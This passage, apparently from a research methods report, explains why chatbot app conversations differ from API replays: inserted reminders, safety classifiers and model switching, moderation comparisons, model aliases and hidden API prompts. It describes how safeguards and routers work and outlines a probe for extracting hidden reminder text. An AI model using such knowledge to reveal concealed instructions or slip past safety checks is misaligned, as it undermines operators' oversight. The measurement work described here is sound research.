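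The alternative is to add personal text. In a 2025 study, Wang and colleagues simulated users in three ways, placing before the question a random conversation from a public collection, a conversation on a related subject, or a short invented profile. The profiles produced the most varied recommendations, more varied even than those of the real users. Matching the amount of variety is not enough, because simulated users' recommendations could vary as much as real users' do and still differ from the ones real users get.

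Each invented profile combined a one-line description, such as a mayor concerned with public health, with five unrelated sentences about hobbies or family. Simulated users would be more realistic if their profiles instead followed the format of ChatGPT's extracted memory sections, which contain dated notes, past topics and usage data.

Wang and colleagues found that simulating users changed benchmark scores. They ran 514 knowledge questions for each of ten simulated users, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash, all ten scores were below the lowest score from the plain API. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini with a past conversation added gave at least one answer that it hadn't given in ten plain runs. Another ten plain runs would also have produced some new answers, so the added text doesn't account for all of the 23%.

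A simulated user also cannot report whether an answer was good. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four language models as judges of personalized research reports. For every item a real user had disliked, the test included two the same user had liked, so always guessing "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the models did significantly better.

Researchers can use memories donated by real users instead of inventing them. Dash and colleagues used donated records, and Garimella examined 12,112 entries from 766 users in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* With the donors' consent, a researcher could replay such entries through the API and compare the answers produced with each person's entries to those produced with an empty context. The consent has to cover sending the entries to the API's provider, since some of Garimella's contained medical details,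 login credentials or information about other people.

However, donors are not typical users. Every participant in Dash and colleagues' study had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT. The dataset also covers only notes written with the `bio` tool, so it leaves out the profile that ChatGPT builds in the background and the choice of what to insert for a given question. When Dash and colleagues trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, the models' notes were only about 60% similar to the real ones. Generating the missing text from a donor's chats would therefore add errors.

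## Text inserted during a conversation

The system prompt is not always the last developer text that a model reads. The app's software can add more in the middle of a chat, usually where the user cannot see it. An inserted reminder typically works like this:

1. The software checks a condition when a new message arrives. The condition may be the length of the conversation, its topic, a signal from a safety classifier, or simply the start of a new turn.
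2. If the condition holds, the software attaches a prepared text at or near the end of the conversation.
3. The model reads the prepared text along with the user's message and writes its answer.
4. The app shows the user the message and the answer, but not the prepared text.

The software could edit the system prompt instead, but Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that the server could then no longer reuse its earlier work on the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), developers pay $10 per million tokens of new input for Fable 5.1 and $0.25 per million for input that the server can reuse. In a 100,000-token conversation, editing the system prompt would therefore cost about $1, compared with 2.5 cents for adding the new text at the end.

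In the API, a developer can add such text to the user's message or send it as a mid-conversation system message. Claude treats text added to the user's message as the user's words. If a mid-conversation system message conflicts with the user's words or the original system prompt, the mid-conversation message takes precedence. Anthropic introduced these messages with Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.7 does not accept them.

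### Claude's reminders

In October 2025, the published prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 ended with a warning from Anthropic that Claude might forget its instructions over long conversations. Reminders could therefore appear at the end of the person's message, inside `long_conversation_reminder` tags. Claude was to follow them where relevant and otherwise continue as normal.

A month later Anthropic listed five other reminders in the prompt for Opus 4.5: `image_reminder`, `cyber_warning`, `system_warning`, `ethics_reminder` and `ip_reminder`. It may send them when the person's message triggers a classifier or when some other condition is met. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), the Spanish edition of the page, also includes the next version, from January 2026. In that version, Anthropic added the long-conversation reminder to the list and replaced the remark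 that Claude may forget with a statement that the reminder helps Claude remember its instructions.

The list has varied by model since then:

| Model | Published prompt | Long-conversation reminder | The five other reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Yes | No |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Yes, in a separate paragraph | Yes |
| Opus 4.5 | 18 January 2026 | Yes | Yes |
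| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 October and 9 November 2026 | No | Yes |
| Opus 4.7, Opus 5 | 9 November 2026 | Yes | Yes |

The September entry comes from Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), and the latest entry for Opus 4.7 comes from Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7*. So the long-conversation reminder was still current for at least two models in November 2026.

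The reminder's absence from the Opus 4.8 prompt is hard to interpret. Anthropic may not send the reminder to that model, or may send it without mentioning it in the prompt. Anthropic could also have moved the text into system messages sent partway through a conversation, which Opus 4.8 was the first model to accept. However, Opus 5 accepts them too, and its prompt still lists the reminder.

Users can type their own tags, including ones that claim to come from Anthropic. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic therefore tells Claude to be cautious about tagged text in the user's message, especially if it encourages Claude to act against its values. Anthropic also says that its real reminders never loosen Claude's restrictions. If a replay includes a reminder but not the core prompt, Claude has no explanation of where the tagged text came from and may mistake it for the user's own words or an attack.

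Anthropic publishes the names of the reminders but not their wording. One copy of the long-conversation reminder circulating among users opens with a passage on people's wellbeing, then tells Claude not to start an answer by praising the question and restricts emojis. The wellbeing passage matches the October 2025 core prompt word for word. The match fits the reminder's stated purpose, but a model asked to recite the reminder could also have copied the passage from its system prompt.

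The ban on praise, however, doesn't appear in the October core prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic sent this version of the reminder to those models, it added a new instruction partway through the chat as well as repeating old ones.

### What users noticed

Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, complains that the reminder turned Claude from a collaborator into a hostile critic, and that users could watch this happen. Fitzgerald wants such safety mechanisms to stay invisible in the backend. Hiding them would make research harder, since a visible trace is one of the few ways an outsider can detect an insertion.

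Complaints about the reminders returned in 2026. Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, a post on a blog about relationships with chatbots, connects the complaints with changes to Anthropic's safeguards and usage policy. It adds that many users had come to Claude in February, after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, and had never heard of the reminders. The post gives two triggers for the reminders, a length threshold and a classifier, but does so in the voice of a chatbot describing what it reads, which is weak evidence of how Anthropic's software works.

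These accounts show that some users found the change abrupt, but neither includes a controlled comparison. A long conversation differs from a short one in many ways besides the reminder.

In 2026 hundreds of users reported that Claude told them to drink water, rest or go to sleep, sometimes at 8:30 in the morning. Noqta (2026) attributes the habit to the wellbeing section of the system prompt and a long-conversation reminder that repeats its instructions. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the habit "a bit of a character tic" and hoped to fix it in future models, which suggests that it comes from training. Claude may have learned from human conversations to end long exchanges this way.

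Some of the reports came after only a brief session, before a reminder triggered by length should have appeared, which is evidence that the reminder isn't the whole explanation. A better test would be to send one of the long conversations through the API without any reminder. If Claude still tells the user to go to bed, the reminder isn't needed to produce the habit.

### Grok's turn file and ChatGPT

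Willison notes that xAI made two repairs to Grok 4 in July 2025 and put one of them, the rule about Grok's own identity, in a separate file called `grok4_system_turn_prompt_v8.j2`. The other went into the system prompt, so anyone who replays only one of the two texts misses a repair.

The file's name most naturally suggests that xAI's software adds the text at every turn, but "system turn" could also mean the opening system message, in which case the text appears only once, at the start. The position matters in a long chat because a rule about Grok's identity stays close to the latest question if it is added every turn, but may be thousands of tokens away by turn 20 if it appears only at the start. A careful replay of Grok 4 would therefore include both positions and compare the answers.

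ChatGPT has no comparable record. OpenAI does not publish any reminders it may insert into ChatGPT conversations, and the leaked texts mostly describe what the model is given at the start of a chat. OpenAI may still insert text that these sources don't show.

ChatGPT takes in some developer text later in a conversation, when a task calls for it to read an instruction file. According to *claude system prompt*, a collection of prompts that its investigators extracted in early 2026, security researchers found a directory of these files, which OpenAI calls skills, inside ChatGPT in late 2025 and could download it as an archive. The Claude app works similarly. In the prompts for Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic instructs Claude to read the relevant `SKILL.md` file before it creates, edits or analyzes a file for the user.

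The model fetches this text with a tool call, whereas the software adds a reminder automatically. A prompt extracted in the first turn contains neither, so a replay that uses only that prompt will lack both.

### Reminders in coding agents

The mechanism is easier to see in coding agents than in chat apps, because coding agents run on the user's own computer and outsiders can read the text in the software. Piebald AI's *Claude Code system prompts* (2026) collects the texts in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and counts their tokens. It explains that the tool has many separate strings instead of one system prompt. Piebald AI updates the collection within minutes of each release, and in June 2026 its changelog covered 210 versions.

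y-agent's *Context Compaction* describes 50 insertions that Claude Code can make during a session. They carry information that changes as the work goes on, and leave the start of the context untouched so that the server can reuse it. Anthropic's documentation gives examples of what developers might insert: files have changed on disk, the token budget is running low, or the user has not heard from Claude in a while.

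January Labs' *Reminders*, the manual for a software library for building agents, describes how developers can add reminders to a conversation. They can attach a reminder as soon as the user's message is created, or later if the conversation meets some condition. They can put it inside the user's text, in a `system-reminder` tag, or next to the text as a separate block. Either way, the model sees the reminder and the user doesn't.

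Since September 2026, developers have been able to mark an inserted reminder as valid for one turn. In Anthropic's example, an agent is fixing a failing test, and after each tool result the software adds a line asking Claude to request several files at once when they don't depend on each other. The line remains in the stored record, but the API stops showing it to Claude when the next user message or tool result arrives. A saved log can therefore contain text that the model no longer receives. The transcript on a user's screen also differs from the model's input, because it leaves out inserted text.

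The same insertion can also affect models differently. Anthropic warns that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message that comes right after a tool result, because it trained them to distrust instructions in that position.

Researchers can also look for inserted text in the public source code of OpenAI's Codex. But the coding tools use texts written for their own purposes, so none of this reveals the wording inserted in the Claude or ChatGPT chat apps.

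### Right at turn 1, wrong at turn 20

The notation used earlier needs one more term for a conversation with several turns. With the checkpoint and settings fixed, the answer at turn t is a draw from

y_t ∼ p(y | c₀, u, h_t, m_t, r_t)

Here c₀ is the common text, u is the text specific to the user, and m_t is the latest message. The history h_t contains all earlier messages and answers. The text r_t is whatever the software inserts at this turn, which is often nothing.

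At turn 1 there is no history and usually no inserted text, so a replay with the right c₀ and u gives the model the right text. By turn 20 the replay can be wrong in two ways. It may lack the reminder that the app would add at that point, and its history may contain answers that the model would have written differently if it had seen the earlier reminders. Adding the correct reminder at turn 20 fixes only the first error.

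A reminder that is unlikely to be triggered by any one message can still be likely to appear at some point in a long conversation. If each message independently had a 5% chance of triggering a reminder, 64% of 20-turn conversations (1 − 0.95²⁰) would contain at least one. The 5% is invented, and real triggers are not independent. They cluster in conversations on sensitive subjects, so many chats about hacking would have several reminders, while most chats about cooking would have none.

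Even a replay of a single question can lack text that the app would have added. For example, a first message about computer viruses might trigger `cyber_warning` immediately.

Inserted text matters a lot for multi-turn studies, such as audits that follow a simulated user with delusions for 20 turns. If an app becomes more critical halfway through, investigators may conclude that the model drifted over time or responded to something the user wrote, but text inserted at that point could produce the same change. If the model does not become more critical through the API, they may attribute the difference to the model version.

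Researchers cannot always repair an old replay by adding a missing reminder. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes an API check that lets newer Claude models reuse their earlier reasoning only if everything before it is unchanged. Anthropic enforces this check by default for accounts created since 31 August 2026. Inserting a reminder at turn 12 therefore invalidates Claude's reasoning from turn 12 onwards. The researcher has to rerun the conversation from there, which is better practice anyway because the later answers should reflect the reminder.

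### One conversation with and without a reminder

Suppose a user spends 19 turns with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a business plan for a bakery, and Claude opens most of its replies with a compliment. In the 20th message, the user says the loan repayments are now in the plan and asks whether it works.

Without an insertion, the last thing Claude reads is this question, after 19 friendly turns. Models tend to continue the pattern of a conversation, so Claude will probably compliment the user again before discussing the repayments.

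When text is inserted, the user's message ends with a tagged block that the user did not write. If the copy circulated by users is accurate, Claude reads an instruction there, just before it replies, never to open by praising an idea. It may then start by saying that the repayments exceed the bakery's expected profit. The criticism could be the same in both versions, but it sounds colder without the compliment.

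The user sees Claude's tone change right after the loan repayments appeared, and may conclude that the repayments ruined the plan. A researcher who scores the replies for warmth may conclude that Sonnet 4.5 gets harsher in long conversations. Either might be right, but neither can tell from the transcript, because it omits the only text that differs between the two versions.

An API experiment can separate the explanations:

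1. Save the first 19 turns, with the core prompt in the system field.
2. Send the 20th message 100 times without the reminder and 100 times with it, and count how many answers open with praise.
3. Send it another 100 times with a neutral text of the same length inside the same tags.

The difference between the two counts in step 2 is the effect of the reminder at that point in this conversation, with a standard error of at most 7 percentage points. Step 3 shows whether the wording matters. If a neutral paragraph reduces praise just as much, the effect comes from the interruption rather than the rule. Comparing the answers without the reminder to answers from early in the conversation shows whether the model drifts by itself.

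### What a rebuilt reminder needs

Five things have to match before an inserted reminder in a replay is equivalent to the one in the app. For Claude's long-conversation reminder, Anthropic has disclosed about half of them:

| Element | What is public | What a researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Nothing official, only users' copies | Extract it from several long chats and note the dates |
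| Trigger | Long conversations, but no threshold | Probe chats of different lengths |
| Position | The end of the person's message | Put it there |
| Role label | Part of the user's message, in tags | Use the user role, not a system message |
| Repetition | Nothing | Test one insertion against one at every later turn |

Putting this reminder in an API system message would give it more authority than it has in the app. This mistake is easy to make because system messages seem like the obvious place for developer text.

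If the threshold depends only on length, a researcher can measure it. The researcher prepares a long conversation, stops it at some point, and asks Claude to repeat any text after the latest question. If Claude produces the reminder, the researcher stops earlier on the next attempt, and otherwise later. Each attempt needs a new chat because the request for hidden text becomes part of the conversation. By halving the range each time, the researcher can locate a threshold between 0 and 100,000 tokens to within 1,000 in seven chats.

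The method needs a control because the reminder may be in Claude's training data. If Claude also recites it in a two-message chat, reciting it is not evidence that the app inserted anything. The method fails altogether if a classifier triggers the reminder, because the trigger then depends on what the user wrote as well as how much.

The published prompts give only the names of the five other reminders and a general statement that a classifier or some other condition can trigger them. A replay of a conversation about hacking, images or copyright cannot include the right reminder unless someone first captures its text in the app.

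## Safety classifiers and model routing

System prompts, tool definitions, memories and reminders all add text that the model reads. Safety classifiers and routers act outside that text, so a researcher with an app's full context would still be missing both. A classifier can block a message, trigger a reminder or send the request to another model.

### How Claude switches models

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Mythos for vetted organizations and Fable for everyone, and restricts Fable with classifiers. Anthropic describes these classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks Fable 5 to do a restricted biology task or when the model produces harmful output.

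At the launch in June 2026, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. If a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the app notified the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

That average is a poor guide to any particular study. Anthropic initially sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, and acknowledged that the safeguards would catch harmless requests too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch, though Fable 5 answered it normally soon afterwards. Anyone who ran a set of biology questions in the app that week may have measured mostly Opus 4.8.

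Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes what happens in the app now:

1. Classifiers check each request together with everything else the model reads, including memory, files, search results and content from connected services.
2. If a classifier flags something, the app runs the request again on an Opus model in the same conversation.
3. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer gives the model that wrote it.
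4. The conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back.

A harmless question can trigger a switch to Opus in one account and not in another, depending on what is in memory. One flagged message at turn 5 of a 20-turn conversation can leave Opus answering the remaining 15 turns. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

Opus models have classifiers of their own, which Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes. The replacement depends on the model and the subject:

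| Model the user selected | Offensive cybersecurity | Restricted biology | Frontier language model development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No switch |

On Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning outright, without a switch.

Safety classifiers have triggered less often since the launch. *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the model's system card by the blogger Zvi, reports that the classifiers on Opus 5 trigger 85% less often than those on Fable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with drops of 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology.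 These figures are relative, so they do not give the share of Fable 5.2 sessions in which another model answers.

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard against helping to develop frontier language models, and it made answers worse without any notice to users. After researchers objected, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. Until then, users who saw no notice could not assume they were getting Fable 5's normal answers.

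### Routing in ChatGPT

OpenAI routes ChatGPT questions that need extra thinking to reasoning models. It also switches models when a conversation turns to sensitive topics, as Turley announced in September 2025. In the statement that Willison reproduces, Turley described these switches as temporary, so ChatGPT, unlike Claude, could return to the original model without the user doing anything.

Turley also said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. According to The Decoder, the switch was obvious only to users who asked, and some of them had identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety". TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* adds that users could not turn the routing off.

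In October, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had been sending messages with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, but would now send them to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model. A study of how GPT-4o responded to distressed ChatGPT users that autumn could therefore include answers from at least three models. OpenAI was describing the GPT-5 generation, and its statements may not hold for the models in ChatGPT today.

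*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o referred a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas to outside help 40 times more often in ChatGPT than through the API. Routing may help explain this difference. If some of the conversations took place after safety routing began, another model may have written some of the referrals. Kirgis and colleagues say that moderation filters and the app's system prompt can also change the output, and their comparison cannot separate these causes.

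### Safeguards on the API

API traffic goes through safety checks too. Since the Claude 4 models, Anthropic has used classifiers that can stop an API answer while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists classifiers on Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI runs extra checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests in ChatGPT, in its coding tool Codex and on the API, according to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. Neither page establishes that the app and the API use the same thresholds.

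The bigger difference for Claude is that the app switches to Opus by default after a block, but the API does not. If a classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, the API returns a technically successful response with no text, a stop reason of `refusal`, and usually a category such as `cyber` or `bio`. A script that saves only the answer's text will record an empty string, and one that searches for phrases like "I can't help with that" will miss the refusal. If the researcher counts these responses as refusals, the API will seem to refuse more often than the app, where Opus may have answered the same question.

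Developers can ask the API to switch models as well. With the `fallbacks` setting at `"default"`, the API retries a refused request on the model that Anthropic recommends for that category, if there is one. This brings the replay closer to the app, but three details need attention:

- **The system prompt.** The API sends the same request to the second model, so Opus 4.8 receives the core prompt that the researcher supplied for Fable 5. In the app, Opus may receive its own core prompt instead, but Anthropic's help pages don't explain which one it gets.
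- **Later turns.** The API keeps using the second model for about an hour, but Anthropic warns that it may try the first one again at any time. In the app, the conversation stays on Opus.
- **Partial answers.** If a classifier interrupts an answer that the API is sending piece by piece, the second model continues from the text already written. Two models can therefore write one answer. If the researcher requests the answer all at once, the second model starts afresh.

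A research prompt can also trigger a classifier for reasons unrelated to its subject. Many experiments include an instruction for the model to write out its reasoning in a marked section before it answers. On the Claude API, this instruction can lead to a refusal in the category `reasoning_extraction`, even when it appears in the system prompt or a tool description. An app user who asked the same question without the instruction would not get this refusal.

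### Moderation in the apps and the APIs

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, tested whether the web apps of Gemini and ChatGPT moderate sensitive subjects more than the matching API models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They wrote 100 statements and questions, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other subjects such as violence and drugs. In one week of October 2025, they sent each item once to each app and each API, always from California. For the apps, they opened a new chat and cleared cookies every time.

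This produced 100 pairs of answers for each company. Two of the investigators judged together which answer in each pair was more moderated, and GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the pairs separately:

| Judge | Gemini: app more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: app more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two investigators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
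| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the apps consistently moderate more. Every comparison in the table is in that direction, but most of the differences are small. The investigators' counts of 6 against 4 and 3 against 1 could easily be chance. For GPT-4o's counts, a sign test, which computes how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed, gives p-values of 0.12 and 0.47.

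Only Claude Haiku's judgments showed large differences, and they matched the investigators' on just 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. Many of the sharpest disagreements between judges were about whether a caution in an otherwise informative answer counts as moderation. ChatGPT's answers were also about twice as long in the app as through the API, averaging 2,752 characters against 1,389, which left more room for cautions.

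Lipphardt and colleagues also used a small model they had trained to recognize moderated answers. For ChatGPT, it classified 86% of the app's answers as moderated and 26% of the API's. For Gemini, it classified fewer of the app's answers as moderated (78%) than the API's (89%). The paper's combined figures, 82% for the apps and 58% for the APIs, don't show that Gemini's app and API differed in the opposite direction from ChatGPT's.

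The study's design does not show whether filters caused any of the differences between the API and app answers. The investigators put a short instruction in the system prompt when using the API, but in the user's message when using the apps, where it came after the company's own system prompt. This difference in prompts could have changed the answers without any filter. Gemini's answers were also shorter in the app than through the API, while ChatGPT's were longer, which a filter that only blocks answers would not explain.

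The study contains one clear case of API filtering. Lipphardt and colleagues wanted to use Gemini as a third automated judge, but the Gemini API blocked every attempt to judge moderation. The stated reason was safety.

Location and date can distort such comparisons. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 700,000 replies from 15 models and found substantial variation across 12 locations. An app account in one country is therefore a poor match for an API script on a server in another.

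In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across systems. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse much more text about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began to refuse text about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. A researcher who compared API answers from July with app answers from September could have mistaken these changes for an effect of the app.

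### What a replay can show about a refusal

A refusal in an app may come from the model's training, its system prompt or a filter. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognize signs of harmful intent in a conversation, refuse, and guide the user toward support. A careful refusal in a conversation about suicide therefore doesn't have to involve a filter.

A replay with the right model and prompt reproduces refusals from the first two sources. It is tempting to subtract these from the app's refusals and attribute the rest to the filter, but this can greatly understate what the filter does. Let M be the set of questions that the model would refuse with the app's prompt, and F the set that the filter blocks. The app refuses every question in either set, so the difference between the app and the replay is

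|M ∪ F| − |M| = |F| − |M ∩ F|

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would refuse 20 of 100 questions and the filter blocks 15, including 10 that the model would have refused anyway. The app then refuses 25 questions and the replay refuses 20, a difference of only 5 even though the filter blocked 15. The overlap is probably large, because companies train models to refuse many of the same requests that they build filters to block.

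The calculation also assumes that the API has no filter, which is often false. If the app's filter switches models instead of blocking, it can reduce refusals, because Opus may answer a question that Fable would have declined.

Comparing Fable with Mythos would be a better way to measure the effect of safety classifiers. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 does not have the classifiers that can decline requests to Fable 5. An organization with access to both could send the same prompts to each through the API, and the difference would be the effect of the classifiers on one underlying model. Most researchers cannot do this because Anthropic limits Mythos to organizations that apply for work in cybersecurity or biomedical research (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

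Repeated runs are less useful for testing filters than for testing models. Anthropic uses what it calls account trust signals in the safeguards for Opus 5 and 5.5, and Help Net Security reports that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 check for patterns of misuse across several requests. Repeated alarming questions from one account may therefore not be independent trials, and a new research account may be treated differently from one with years of ordinary use.

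### Visible signs of a filter or a switch

Some signs help to distinguish a filter from the model, but each has other possible explanations:

| Sign | What it suggests | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A notice about a switch or a safety check | A classifier flagged something in the conversation | The cause may be a file or memory, and some interventions have no notice |
| A model label on the answer | Another model replied | The label is a product name, not a checkpoint |
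| Text that stops or disappears midway | A check on the output | A lost connection can look the same |
| An unusual delay | An extra check or a second attempt | Reasoning, tools and busy servers also cause delays |
| A refusal category in the API | The type of classifier involved | It applies to the API request, not to the app |

A notice doesn't always mean the company withheld anything. In ChatGPT, an extra check can delay an answer that then continues as normal. OpenAI also says that a notice alone does not mean the user broke its rules.

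Asking ChatGPT which model is active is unreliable because the router chooses a model separately for each message. "Which model are you?" is not a sensitive question, so the default model may answer it even if another model wrote the reply the researcher is asking about.

The API gives more detail, but its labels are also easy to misread. Anthropic explains in a developer guide that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both have the stop reason `refusal`, and that the category identifies the classifier. The category can be empty, which leaves the source unclear. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records the result as `content_filter` if every model in a chain of fallbacks declines. A researcher who counts only that label may attribute some of the models' own refusals to a filter.

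A saved transcript may omit signs of safety filtering or model routing that appeared while the answer was loading. If text appears and then vanishes, a copy made afterwards contains only the final message, so the researcher needs a timestamped screen recording. If the app checks the whole answer before showing any of it, the recording may show only a delay.

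## Model versions, sampling and serving

An app and an API can give different answers under the same model name even when no classifier or router is involved. The name may refer to two checkpoints, and a single checkpoint can run with different settings on different servers.

### Names that move

OpenAI sells API access to `chat-latest`, which is meant to match the model in ChatGPT. The name is an alias that OpenAI can point to a new checkpoint at any time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released `chat-latest` on 5 May 2026 and updated it four times by 7 October. Until June, the alias meant the latest Instant model in ChatGPT. In August, OpenAI redefined it as the latest model for Plus and Pro subscribers, and in October it added Business and Enterprise users. Neither later definition mentions the free plan.

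The token limits also changed while the model name stayed the same. In June 2026, OpenAI's *chat-latest* listed a context window of 128,000 tokens and a maximum answer of 16,384 tokens. By July, OpenAI's *Chat Latest* listed limits of 400,000 and 128,000.

A snapshot is a version that developers can lock in to keep a model's behavior consistent. OpenAI used to put a date in the name, as in `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05`, but the only snapshot listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is `gpt-6-astra`. Anthropic has also dropped the date, going from `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` for Haiku 4.5 to `claude-fable-5-2` for Fable 5.2. An undated name may still refer to one fixed checkpoint, but a researcher can't tell from the name.

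For their 2026 audit, Wang and colleagues matched GPT 5.3 Instant in ChatGPT to the alias `gpt-5.3-chat-latest`. They collected answers from 6 March to 24 May, and OpenAI updated the alias during that period, on 16 March. They sent each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other, so the app and the API may have changed together, but benchmarks they ran before and after the update may describe different models. Nobody can now repeat the test because OpenAI scheduled the alias to shut down on 10 August 2026.

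Anthropic's published prompts also remain available after it retires the models they were written for. Anthropic says it retired Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from its API in June 2026 and has scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November. Researchers can still apply for access to Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 through a special program.

### Settings that nobody chose

A request that leaves a setting blank gets the company's default, which can change from one model to the next. OpenAI's default reasoning effort was medium for GPT-5, none for GPT-5.1 and medium for GPT-5.5. A researcher who changed only the model name from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 also turned reasoning off. Anthropic turned reasoning on by default in Sonnet 5, and users of the Fable models cannot turn it off.

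Companies rarely disclose whether an app uses the same defaults as the API. Anthropic did for Opus 4.8, stating that effort is high by default "across all surfaces". Wang and colleagues had to guess for Gemini 3 Flash, so they set the API's thinking level to low to match the app's "Fast" option and to high to match "Thinking".

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 by default keeps its reasoning from all earlier turns of a conversation, while earlier models keep only the reasoning from the current turn. Replaying the same 20-turn conversation can therefore give two models different amounts of text to work from.

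Temperature changes the probabilities themselves. If the model gives token i a score ℓᵢ, the probability of that token at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

If a model must answer yes or no and answers yes 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, the same weights answer yes 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the company's typical top-p threshold as 0.99 or 0.999, which removes only the last 1% or 0.1% of the probability.

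Researchers can no longer adjust temperature or top-p on many new models. Anthropic's API returns an error if a request to Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5 sets either to a non-default value. GPT-6 Astra does not accept custom values either, and according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the rest of the family accepts them only with reasoning off. The temperature sweep that Wang and colleagues ran on older models would fail on these. Fixed settings make API studies easier to compare, but a replay cannot match the app if the app runs at a different temperature.

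Watermarking may also affect sampling. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that on certain platforms, text from Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that software can detect. Some watermarking methods make certain words more frequent, while others leave average word frequencies unchanged. Anthropic does not specify its method in the release notes, but it warns that changing the temperature in a request may also cause Sonnet 4.6 to produce unmarked text.

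Length limits affect both the input and the answer. Since April 2026, Anthropic's API has returned an error when a request to Sonnet 4.5 exceeds 200,000 tokens. An app has to keep working during a long chat, so it may drop or summarize the early messages, and the user may not know when this happens. The API caller sets the limit on answer length. Sonnet 5 splits text into about 30% more tokens than its predecessor did, so a limit of 1,024 tokens now allows nearly a quarter less text. A script from 2025 could therefore cut off answers that the app would show in full.

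### Hidden text in API calls

OpenAI also adds its own text to API calls. Its Model Spec of May 2024 defined a "platform" role for such messages, separate from the developer's (OpenAI (2024)). In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply on the company's behalf confirmed that OpenAI appended a sentence about the knowledge cutoff to the system message for GPT-4o mini. Without that sentence, the model made more mistakes about recent events.

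GPT-5's hidden system prompt in the API was longer than one sentence. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through the API, with "speak french" as the system prompt. It gave the correct date in French, so the custom prompt had not replaced the hidden one. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted a text that described GPT-5 as an assistant accessed via an API, with output that code might need to read. The text set the desired "oververbosity" to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10 and ended with "Juice: 64", which seems to control the amount of reasoning.

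Willison could not confirm the wording. But he asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity without mentioning a number and got an answer of about 3 out of 10, which is good evidence for that line. The instruction might partly explain why Lipphardt and colleagues got answers twice as long from ChatGPT as from the GPT-5 API in October 2025.

*OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* (2026), another forum thread, includes a longer version that a developer extracted. In it, OpenAI asks for concise answers without emojis, bars openings such as "Great question", and tells the model to avoid sycophantic flattery. If the text is accurate, an API test of flattery with an empty system field measures a model that has already been told not to flatter.

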